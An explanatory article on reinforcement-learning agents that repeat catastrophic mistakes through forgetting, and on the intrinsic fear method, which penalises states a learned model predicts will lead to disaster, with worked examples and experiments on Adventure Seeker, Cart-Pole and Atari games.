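# Intrinsic Penalties for Predicted Catastrophic States in Reinforcement Learning

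## Reinforcement learning, catastrophic states and learned penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most errors do little harm, but a few can wreck a machine or injure someone. An agent that has learned to avoid such disasters may later forget how and cause them again. One remedy, introduced in 2016, is called intrinsic fear. A second model learns to predict how likely each situation is to lead to disaster, and the agent subtracts that prediction from its reward.

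### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with an open staircase. Its *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, which here means its position, its battery level and where the dust is. Its *actions* are moves in four directions. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number, such as 1 for a dusty tile and 0 for a clean one.

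A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a mathematical description of such a task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got to its current tile.

The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

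r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward or penalty ten steps away, such as the penalty for falling down the stairs, counts for about a third of its full value.

### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Q-learning is a method for estimating how good each action is. Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With correct values of Q, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after each step. When action a in state s has brought reward r and a new state s′, the update is

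Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, by the agent's own current estimates.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applies the rule to a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first run to reach the rewarded exit changes only the value of the last step, which rises to 1. On the second run the value of the step before it rises to 0.9, and on the third the step before that rises to 0.81, so value spreads backwards from the reward.

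Low values spread backwards less readily than high ones, because the formula takes the maximum over actions. The value of a tile beside the stairs depends only on the best action there, which is to turn away, so being near the stairs doesn't lower it. A standard textbook example is a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 100. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs right along the cliff, and the agent occasionally falls because it still makes some of its moves at random.

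Those random moves are deliberate, because an agent that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one. Most Q-learners therefore use an *ε-greedy* rule, which picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the highest-rated one. With four actions and ε = 0.1, a robot beside the stairs has a one in forty chance of picking the stairs each time it acts.

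A table of Q-values works for a corridor, but not for a robot with a camera, which never sees exactly the same image twice. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that computes Q-values from the state. Similar states then get similar values, even if the agent hasn't experienced each one. However, adjusting the function for one state also changes the values of others. Q-learning with a table is proven to converge on the correct Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but that proof no longer applies with function approximation.

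Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning to train a deep neural network to play seven video games. Their *deep Q-network*, or DQN, took the last four screen frames as input and produced one Q-value for each action. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's Q-value and the target. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

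Much of the success came from a *replay buffer*. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network learns poorly from a stream of near-duplicates. The DQN therefore stored each transition (state, action, reward, next state) and trained on random draws from the store. The buffer held the latest one million frames, with new ones overwriting the oldest. Mnih and colleagues note that such a buffer does not distinguish important transitions from trivial ones. They also set every negative reward to −1 during training so that one learning rate would work across games. As a result, a small loss counted as much as a ruinous one.

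Intrinsic fear was first added to the plain DQN, whose replay buffer and random moves both help explain why disasters recur. The plain DQN is now long out of date, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its successors as a series of fixes for its overestimated values, crude exploration and inefficient learning from replay.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, define a *catastrophic state* by reference to good behaviour: it is a state that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. For the robot, that is the bottom of the stairs. A *danger state* is one from which a catastrophic state is only a few steps away. More exactly, let d(s, c) be the number of transitions on the shortest path from state s to catastrophic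 state c. Then s is a danger state if d(s, c) < k for at least one c, where k is the *fear radius*. With k = 3, the danger states are the two rows of tiles nearest the drop. (Where chance affects the moves, the mean number of steps on the quickest route takes the place of the path length.)

The distance depends on which outcomes are possible, however unlikely, so a tile by the stairs is a danger state under both a careful policy and a reckless one. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, had instead defined risk as the probability of entering an "error state", one that is undesirable or dangerous to enter, under a given policy. By that measure, the same tile can have almost no risk or a high risk, depending on what the robot tends to do next.

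The definition of a danger state rests on two assumptions. The first is that catastrophes are hard to reach from most states, since if any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state. Lipton and colleagues reply that the physical world doesn't change so abruptly, as a parked car is not underwater a second later. The second assumption is that an optimal policy also rarely enters the danger states. This holds for a staircase in an empty corner, but not if the dustiest tile in the flat is on the landing, where a penalty will reduce the reward the robot earns.

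In the older paper *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, who were interested in controlling industrial plants, instead call a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold τ. Lipton and colleagues restate this as a *return* below the threshold, but a return adds up many rewards, so enough good ones can outweigh a disaster. Under the original definition, a transition with a reward below τ is fatal whatever rewards follow it.

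Hans and colleagues then work backwards from fatal transitions. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. It is *critical* if it is not yet supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. Their test case, a simplified gas turbine, shows why these extra terms are necessary. More fuel gives more power but also feeds a damaging hum in the combustion chamber. With fuel f on a scale from 0 to 1, the hum is multiplied by 2f at each step, so it grows when fuel is above half. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below the threshold of −1. At f = 0.95 with a hum of 6, the simulator's reward formula gives about +2.3. But fuel can drop by only 0.05 a step, so even if the controller starts cutting it at once, the next reward is about −1.3. The state is therefore supercritical despite its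 high reward. Supercritical states are closely related to dead ends, from which a bad outcome follows whatever the agent does.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by whether the agent can get back to where it started, not by reward. Exploration algorithms commonly assume that every state is reachable from every other. This property is called *ergodicity*, and informally it means that any mistake can eventually be undone. The assumption fails when a helicopter crashes or a skier enters a valley with no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent halted at a random moment while following it can still return to its home state with probability at least δ.

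Lipton and colleagues paraphrase this as a definition of fatal states, those with no way back to the start, which omits part of the argument. Moldovan and Abbeel deliberately attach safety to policies rather than to states. In their small example, two policies begin with the same action in the same state, but one remains safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. The shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because the outcome depends on what the agent does there and how often. They object to rules that put a fixed set of states off limits. A penalty applied on every visit does grow with the number of visits, but a predictor that takes only the state as input will still give that state the same score under both policies.

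In the flat, the definitions give different results. If a door swings shut behind the robot, the robot can no longer return to its charging dock, but nothing terrible has happened. If it tips over an expensive vase, it can still return, and whether the step was fatal in the sense of Hans and colleagues depends on whether the reward accounts for the vase. The definitions also require different knowledge. A reward threshold is useful only when the reward already accounts for the harm, while judging whether the robot can return requires beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. The approach of Lipton and colleagues requires less, only a person or signal that can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

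### Paying for novelty, charging for danger

The reward for dust is *extrinsic*: it comes from the environment. An *intrinsic* reward is one that the agent computes for itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual way to combine them,

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

with β as a weight. Most intrinsic rewards are bonuses for curiosity. They help where extrinsic reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find any. Some pay for prediction error, that is, for events the agent's model failed to foresee. Others pay for novelty. A typical bonus of this second type, which *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses, is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen an observation: 1 for the first sighting, 0.5 for the fourth. Such bonuses can misfire. In that paper's example, the agent earns more by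 leaving a randomly changing display switched on than by inspecting something that would tell it about the world.

Methods of the intrinsic fear type keep the same arrangement and reverse the sign. Their general form is

r′ = r − λ · D(s′)

D is a *danger predictor*, any learned model that scores how likely a state or action is to lead to catastrophe, and λ is the *fear factor*, which sets how much weight the prediction gets. Suppose a dusty tile on the landing is worth 1 and has a predicted danger of 0.3. At λ = 2 the tile is still worth 0.4. At λ = 5 it is worth −0.5, and the robot will leave the dust unless the tile leads to something better. Lipton and colleagues place the subtraction inside the Q-learning target. This compensates for the weakness shown in the cliff example, because a tile near the edge now loses value directly, even if the robot can safely leave it.

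The idea is still in use. Sanchez (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, derives a fear-like reward from a neural network with an added memory, for a simulated pavement on which death ends the episode without explanation. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, subtract λ times a fear signal from the value of a driving action. They also measure curiosity, as prediction error, but do not reward it, and a high reading makes the car quicker to hand control to an expert.

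According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an intrinsic reward changes the task the agent is solving and may pull the policy away from the best one if it persists. Designers can let a curiosity bonus fade as the agent learns its environment, but a penalty for danger has to stay as long as the danger does, so it may keep affecting the policy this way.

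This makes λ hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent takes the reward and accepts the fall; if it is too large, the agent avoids useful states or does nothing. Sanchez found that changing the threshold at which the fear response switches on produced a range of behaviours resembling anxiety disorders. Murphy gives a form of added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. The agent gives back on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. A fixed penalty for predicted danger does not generally have this form, so it carries no such guarantee.

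The predictor also needs labels. If they come from the agent's own catastrophes, at least one must happen before the predictor can learn, and someone must decide how many of the preceding steps count as dangerous. Labels from a simulator, a human or a predicted cost avoid some of those accidents, but any errors in them carry over into the penalty.

The hardest states to handle are those the predictor has never seen. A network returns a number for any input, and nothing in the formula forces that number to be high for a balcony when all the training examples were stairs. Hu and colleagues add the model's own uncertainty to the fear signal, so the agent is penalized for uncertainty as well as for expected harm. This helps to the extent that uncertainty rises in unfamiliar states. The set of unfamiliar states also shifts, because each change in the penalty changes the policy, and the new policy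 takes the agent to different states that the predictor then has to score.

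## Why a trained agent repeats its worst mistakes

Lipton and colleagues call an agent's relapse into disasters it had learned to avoid the Sisyphean curse, after the figure in Greek myth whose boulder rolls back down the hill each time he has nearly pushed it to the top. They describe a cycle:

1. The agent trains on data that include disasters and arrives at a safe policy.
2. The safe policy produces new data, in which disasters are rare or absent.
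3. Training on the new data changes the network until its policy leads to disaster again.

The third step is a case of *catastrophic forgetting*, a network's loss of earlier learning when the data it trains on change. ("Catastrophic" describes the forgetting here, and the term applies equally to a network that forgets how to recognise cats.)

A table of Q-values doesn't have this problem. It has a separate entry for each action in each state, and Q-learning updates only the entry for the action the agent has just taken. Suppose the robot vacuum has fallen down the stairs and the entry for stepping off the top tile is now −100. The robot can clean the rest of the flat for a year and that entry will stay at −100, because only another step off the tile can change it. A neural network uses the same weights for every tile, so a year of training on the kitchen and hall also shifts its estimate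 for the top of the stairs, and the robot collects no new data there to correct it.

### Adventure Seeker

Lipton and colleagues built a very simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle at work. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the new position is

s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

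where the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the step itself. The reward each turn equals s, so standing higher pays more. A player who passes either end falls off and the game ends.

The best policy is to move right when s is below some threshold and left when it is above. At s = 0.99, a move to the right has a 50% chance of ending in a fall, and a move to the left has about a 2% chance. If the agent turns back at 0.9 instead, each excursion above 0.9 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a fall.

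With a discount factor of 0.99, staying around 0.9 for good is worth about 90, and starting from 0.5 and climbing to 0.9 is worth about 83. A straight line through those two points gives about 92 at s = 0.99. The correct value of moving right from there is only about half that, because half of such moves end in a fall. The network can learn about this sudden drop only from falls, and a player who reliably turns back at 0.9 no longer falls. All the new data come from the part of the hill where higher is better. If the network extends that pattern to the edge, it will rate "right" above "left" all the way up, and the player will walk off. Random exploration rarely causes a fall, since each move covers only 0.01 and falling from 0.9 takes a long run of random moves.

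The DQN's behavior matched this account. It soon found a nearly optimal threshold policy, but with more training it switched back and forth between that policy and one that always moved right. In every run, the number of catastrophes per turn settled at a constant level that further training did not reduce. This happened with and without a replay buffer.

The DQN also reached a constant catastrophe rate on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. So the problem can arise even when the reward doesn't increase as the agent gets closer to a catastrophe.

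A constant accident rate is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it. Random moves could also cause accidents at a steady rate, and an agent that has always underestimated how bad a disaster is may repeat it without having forgotten anything. Better evidence comes from experiments that isolate the parts of the cycle: shared weights, data that depend on the policy, and continued training.

### Shared weights and shifting data

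According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), one training step of a DQN on Atari games typically changes the highest-rated action in about 10% of all states. Much of this churn may be unnecessary, but it makes the agent try enough different actions that ε-greedy exploration can be switched off. Near a hazard such as a staircase, however, churn is harmful because trying a different action could cause a fall.

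Sharing weights between states doesn't make forgetting inevitable. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose testing for forgetting by training a learner on its own predictions. These contain no new information, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has forgotten something. They prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which keeps a full probability distribution over its parameters, passes this test even though its parameters change with each observation. Neural networks trained by gradient descent failed it in every setting they tried, including a DQN on Cart-Pole. The forgetting therefore comes from keeping one set of weights and adjusting it to the latest batch of data. Exact Bayesian updating would avoid this, but it is impractical for large networks.

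The clearest evidence on policy-dependent data comes from language models. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, coding and logic puzzles by reinforcement learning and saved the successful answers. They then trained two fresh copies of each starting model on those answers, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order. For each problem, they measured how far the final success rate fell below its earlier peak. The copies trained in the original order lost more in all six settings. For one coding model, the average loss was 12.4 percentage points, against 4.3 with shuffling. Both copies trained on the same answers, so the difference must come from the order, which the changing policy had determined. The original order also produced higher peaks, so it increased both learning and forgetting.

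A replay buffer weakens the link between policy and data but doesn't remove it. After a million safe frames, the original DQN's buffer no longer contains any disasters. An unlimited buffer would keep them, but the agent would sample them less and less often. If 1,000 of 100 million stored frames show disasters, an agent that trains on 32 frames per update will see one about every 3,000 updates. Lipton and colleagues argue that the agent eventually forgets even then. That may be too pessimistic, because the further an estimate drifts from the truth, the larger the correction when the agent samples a stored disaster.

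### Switching off learning in Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, directly tested the role of continued training. Their main aim was to train agents without a single catastrophe, using human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). A person watches the agent play and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one before it happens, and the agent receives a penalty for the action it tried to take. After about four and a half hours, a *blocker*, which is a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions, takes over for the rest of training.

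The researchers chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. HIRL agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, however, the blocker let some catastrophes through. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

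In one comparison group, a person blocked the agents' catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards the agents received only a penalty for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling towards zero in any of the games.

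To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent in Pong attempted a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. The agent used A3C, an algorithm that learns a probability for each action and has no replay buffer. It normally picks actions at random according to these probabilities, so the attempts could have been nothing more than bad luck. The researchers therefore made some agents deterministic, always taking the most probable action. They also stopped some from learning by setting the learning rate to zero. These are the catastrophes attempted per episode, with standard errors in brackets:

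| How the agent picks actions | Still learning (rate 10⁻⁴) | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing random choice while the agent was still learning made the catastrophe rate more than six times higher, so random choice can't be the main cause. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters with random choice and to zero without it. The remaining 0.003 is due to random choice, because an agent with a fixed policy will still occasionally take a catastrophic action if the policy gives that action even a tiny probability.

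Saunders and colleagues also tracked how likely the normal agent was to choose a catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, this probability still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. These swings may explain why the deterministic agent did worse. When a bad action briefly becomes the most probable one, a deterministic agent takes it every time, while an agent that samples its actions still usually picks something else.

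The researchers conclude that the agent had to keep causing catastrophes to relearn how bad they are. The test shows that the attempts return when learning continues, but it can't distinguish gradual forgetting from a process in which any update may disturb what the agent has learned about an unrelated state. In both cases, the agent needs new examples of the catastrophe to correct the error.

### Forgetting in current algorithms

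Algorithms newer than the DQN and A3C also forget. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the DQN and three later methods, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with a replay buffer. For all four, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then partly or fully recovered. The drops still occurred when the agents kept their replay buffers. A brief drop hardly affects average performance, but an agent that had learned to stay off the stairs could fall during one.

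How much an agent forgets depends on the algorithm. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to park at a series of angles. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains only on data from its latest policy, lost earlier parking skills as it learned new ones, as did Drama, which learns a model of its environment. Soft actor-critic (SAC) kept the earlier skills for as long as its replay buffer held enough of the old samples.

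In those experiments, somebody else changed the task, whereas the Sisyphean curse concerns an agent whose task stays the same. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, describe a similar failure in that setting. They trained PPO to find a goal in a small grid of four connected rooms, and its performance collapsed after about 80 rounds of training. The agent had wrong value estimates for places it rarely visited, and its policy then changed to avoid those places, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. Their solution is to hold one policy fixed while a second policy explores and gathers the missing data. This works well when the missing data are about a distant goal, but less well when they are about a catastrophe such as falling down the stairs, because the agent would have to fall to gather them.

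*RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, on three language-model tasks and a robotic one. For the same improvement on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier ability, because their behaviour changed less. The losses can still be large. When Shen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its success rates rose by an average of 28.2 points to their peaks and then fell by 17.5.

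An agent that has forgotten a danger can relearn it by causing the disaster again, which may be why the DQN's catastrophe rate stayed constant instead of rising. Losing a skill can instead stop learning. On one type of puzzle, a model trained by Shen and colleagues stopped producing correct answers to problems it had once solved, so it had nothing to reinforce and learning stalled.

Current algorithms clearly still forget. It is less certain that they still repeat disasters at a constant rate, because these newer studies measure lost performance and none reruns the Pong test.

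### Larger penalties, frozen policies and stored failures

A larger penalty does not reliably prevent these mistakes, because a penalty affects the network only through training samples that contain it, and a safe policy stops producing those samples. Catastrophes continued in Pong and Road Runner even though the penalties already outweighed anything the agent could gain. Very large penalties can also make training harder, because deep reinforcement learning works poorly with extreme values.

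Another option is to stop training once the agent is safe. This worked in Pong, where the deterministic agent with learning switched off attempted no catastrophes. But the designer has to stop at the right moment. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares final policies with the best ones saved during training, with a backup controller stepping in to keep the system safe. On Cart-Pole, some final DQN policies had collapsed, and the backup controller's intervention rate reached 38.6%, while SAC's final policies were stable. A frozen policy also can't adapt if the environment changes, and freezing doesn't prevent disasters before training stops.

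Elastic weight consolidation is a compromise that lets the network keep learning but penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that standard safe-learning methods reduced safety violations but forgot more, while methods designed to prevent forgetting had more violations. A method that combined weight protection with a safety objective had the fewest violations and the second-lowest forgetting, but it earned less reward.

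Lipton and colleagues found no improvement over the plain DQN when they stored past failures and trained on them more often, which seems the most direct remedy. They suspect that the agent needs to learn about a whole danger zone. In Adventure Seeker, for example, replaying the final step of each fall teaches the agent to turn back only at the edge, where noise can still carry it over. They give no figures for the comparison with the plain DQN, so it is weak evidence against replaying failures in general. Replay can reduce forgetting. When Shen and colleagues mixed old successful answers into training, the eight-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5.

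Stored failures can also train a separate model that predicts danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. Its *safety critic*, a network that estimates whether the robot will stay upright over the next half second or so, trains on batches that take a fixed share from a buffer of safe transitions and a fixed share from a buffer of unsafe ones. The critic therefore keeps training on falls after the robot has almost stopped falling. Like Lipton and colleagues, the researchers argue that failures become rare as the policy improves, so a predictor trained on recent data would forget them. The robot fell less often than one trained with plain PPO, but the critic also corrected the robot's actions as it walked, so it's unclear how much the buffer of unsafe transitions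 contributed.

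## The intrinsic fear algorithm and its experiments

Intrinsic fear also stores past failures, but uses them to train a separate network, the fear model, to estimate how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The agent still learns by Q-learning, but subtracts the estimated danger from its targets.

Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* and tested it on two toy tasks. The paper appeared at a workshop on reliable machine learning at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the Future of Life Institute listed it among the conference's safe-exploration papers that year. Later revisions added theory and the Atari game Seaquest, and the final version of 2018 added two more Atari games.

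### One turn of the algorithm

The fear model is a classifier that takes a state and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the toy tasks, it had the same design as the Q-network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. The two networks had separate weights, although Lipton and colleagues note that they could share some.

Besides the usual replay buffer, the algorithm keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer, which hold single states instead of transitions. Each turn has four steps:

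1. The agent chooses an action by the ε-greedy rule, and the resulting transition goes into the replay buffer.
2. If the action caused a catastrophe, the last k states before it go into the danger buffer and the episode's earlier states go into the safe buffer.
3. The Q-network trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, using targets that include the penalty.
4. The fear model trains on a batch of states, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0.

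Suppose a player in Adventure Seeker falls off the hill on turn 60 and the fear radius k is 5. The states from turns 56 to 60 go into the danger buffer, and those from turns 1 to 55 go into the safe buffer. If the player had fallen on turn 4, all four states would have gone into the danger buffer.

The designer has to supply only the number k and a signal that a catastrophe has happened, which in both toy tasks is the end of the game. Lipton and colleagues see k as an easy way to convey what the designer knows about the task, because marking out the dangerous part of a large state space by hand would be much harder.

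### Why the danger records last

The danger buffer never discards anything, and half of every batch used to train the fear model comes from it. With batches of 32, the model trains on 16 danger states in every update, however long ago the last fall was. This solves a sampling problem that affects even an unlimited replay buffer, where disasters make up a shrinking share of what the agent samples.

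The fear model's learning task is also easier than the Q-network's. Its labels are fixed at 0 or 1, whereas a Q-learning target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in one estimate can spread to others.

The Q-network can still forget. But the algorithm recalculates the penalty every time it draws a transition, so the agent can relearn the danger from near misses, even if the replay buffer no longer contains any falls. If the Q-network drifts and the player starts to climb past the old turning point, the player passes through states that the fear model scores as dangerous. Those transitions enter the replay buffer, and training on them lowers the value of climbing further. Lipton and colleagues compare the penalty to a parent's scolding, which can teach a child not to run with a knife before anyone gets hurt.

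The correction takes time. An agent that crosses the danger zone in five moves gets only five updates on the way, from batches that may not include the new transitions. The method should work best when the agent repeatedly turns back at the lower edge of the danger zone, because it then keeps collecting mildly dangerous transitions without falling.

Permanent records have a drawback too. In Cart-Pole, an untrained agent drops the pole from positions that a skilled agent could easily recover from, and those positions stay in the danger buffer. As the agent improves, it may pass through them safely and add them to the safe buffer as well, which lowers their danger score. But the 2016 version sorts an episode's states only when the episode ends, so an agent that stops having accidents stops adding to either buffer, and its fear model keeps training on the accidents of an earlier, less skilled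 policy.

### The changed target

The ordinary Q-learning target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The intrinsic fear target, as printed, is

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state. If s′ ends the episode, there are no future rewards to add, and the target is r − λ.

The printed target omits the discount factor γ, probably by mistake, since the same paper includes it in the ordinary formula. Without discounting, a player who collects 0.9 per turn and never falls would have an infinite return, and the value estimates would keep growing. Hu and colleagues keep γ in their own fear-based update for driving. They show that the update is a *contraction* as long as reward and fear are bounded, which means that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge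 to one set of estimates, which would not be guaranteed with γ = 1.

For example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 40, a player at position 0.97 on the hill moves right to 0.98, where the predicted danger is 0.3. The Q-network currently gives the best action at 0.98 a value of 90. The reward for the turn is 0.97, so the ordinary target is 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.07. The penalty is 40 × 0.3 = 12, which lowers the target to 78.07. (The printed formula, without γ, would give 78.97.) If the agent used a table with a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 90 for moving right would fall to about 88.8. A neural network makes a similar partial correction by adjusting its weights.

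Whether the player turns back depends on how this compares with moving left. Suppose that move leads to 0.96, where the best action has a value of 88 and the predicted danger is 0.2:

| Move from 0.97 | Ordinary target | Penalty | Target with fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to 0.98 | 90.07 | 12 | 78.07 |
| Left, to 0.96 | 88.09 | 8 | 80.09 |

The agent learns to keep climbing without the penalty but learns to turn back when the penalty is added, because the extra danger at 0.98 reduces the reward by 4 and the extra height adds only about 2.

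A fear factor of 40 is very large for this game, where the reward is never more than 1 per turn. The penalty for entering any state with a predicted danger above 0.025 is larger than the reward the agent could get from one turn there. In practice, the agent will avoid every state with even a slight predicted danger.

### Choosing the fear radius

The fear radius has to leave the agent enough time to escape. In Adventure Seeker, five moves cover about 0.05 of the hill, and a player that close to the edge can still walk the other way. Cart-Pole is harder because the pole has momentum. Each step in the standard simulator lasts a fiftieth of a second, so a warning five steps ahead comes a tenth of a second before the fall. By then the pole may be tipping too fast for any sequence of pushes to save it. Lipton and colleagues found that intrinsic fear didn't help when the fear model flagged only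 states that were already lost. A penalty on such states can't help the agent choose a better action, because every action leads to the same result.

Their first attempts at Cart-Pole used a shorter radius, and the results varied widely from run to run. On the good runs, the agent had only a few hundred catastrophes over millions of steps. To see why the others went wrong, the researchers looked at the fear models' predictions. On the bad runs, the fear model put the danger above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before each catastrophe, which was too late. On the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5.

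They suspect that these graded predictions helped because they gave the Q-network more to learn from. If the danger score jumps from 0 to 1 just before the fall, every earlier state looks equally safe. With a gradual rise, the agent can learn while there is still time to recover that a push that lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.2 is better than one that raises it to 0.4.

The researchers therefore increased the radius to 20, which puts more states in both buffers. For example, a slight tilt might come 15 steps before a fall in one episode and 50 steps before a fall in another, so the fear model gives it an intermediate score. This explanation is plausible, but it came from inspecting runs after the fact, and the researchers didn't test it separately, for instance by smoothing the labels while keeping the radius fixed.

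A longer radius mislabels safe states as dangerous early in training. An untrained Cart-Pole agent drops the pole in fewer than 20 steps, so with k = 20 every state it visits goes into the danger buffer, including the upright starting position. The safe buffer is empty or nearly empty, and the fear model learns to classify every state as dangerous. The researchers found that training diverged with this radius.

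Their solution was to phase in the penalty. At step t, the fear factor is

λₜ = min(λ, λt/k_λ)

where k_λ is the number of steps it takes to reach full strength. For Cart-Pole, k_λ was one million. After 100,000 steps, then, the penalty had a tenth of its final size. This gave the agent time to learn to balance for more than 20 steps, and so to supply some safe states, before the penalty became large.

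The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. The 2016 version phases in the penalty at every step, but a misplaced bracket subtracts it from the next state instead of from that state's value. The 2018 version corrects the bracket but phases in the penalty only at the final step of an episode and uses the full λ at all other steps. Implemented as written, this would defeat the purpose of the phase-in, because the false alarms early in training come from ordinary states. Anyone who reimplements the method should follow the text on this point.

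### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

The five tasks used these settings:

| Task | Catastrophe | Fear radius k | Fear factor λ | Phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off either end of the hill | 5 | 40 | 1,000 steps |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | 20 | Not stated | 1 million steps |
| Seaquest, Asteroids, Freeway | Losing a life | 5 | 0.5 | Not stated |

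On Adventure Seeker, no agent with intrinsic fear fell after the first 14 episodes, while the plain DQN kept falling at a constant rate. The agents were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that the change to the target caused the difference in this game.

How well the surviving agents played is less clear. An agent that never falls collects reward forever, so its total undiscounted reward is unbounded whether it stays at 0.9 or at 0.5. With γ = 0.99, however, staying at 0.9 gives a discounted return of about 90, and staying at 0.5 gives only about 50. A fear factor as large as 40 could easily have kept the agents lower than necessary, and we couldn't tell from the number of falls.

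On Cart-Pole, the plain DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while good runs with intrinsic fear had a few hundred. Those good runs used the shorter radius, and the bad runs from the same trials have no published count, so the figures compare a typical DQN with a successful fear agent. The results with the final radius of 20 appear only as plots averaged over five runs, in which intrinsic fear again did far better than the DQN.

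Lipton and colleagues also tested whether the repeated disasters were specific to Q-learning. A Q-learning target assumes that the agent will take the best action next, even though ε-greedy agents sometimes act at random. Expected SARSA instead averages the values of the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. If Q-learning's assumption had caused the disasters, Expected SARSA should have reduced them. It didn't solve the problem on either toy task, which fits the explanation that the network forgets.

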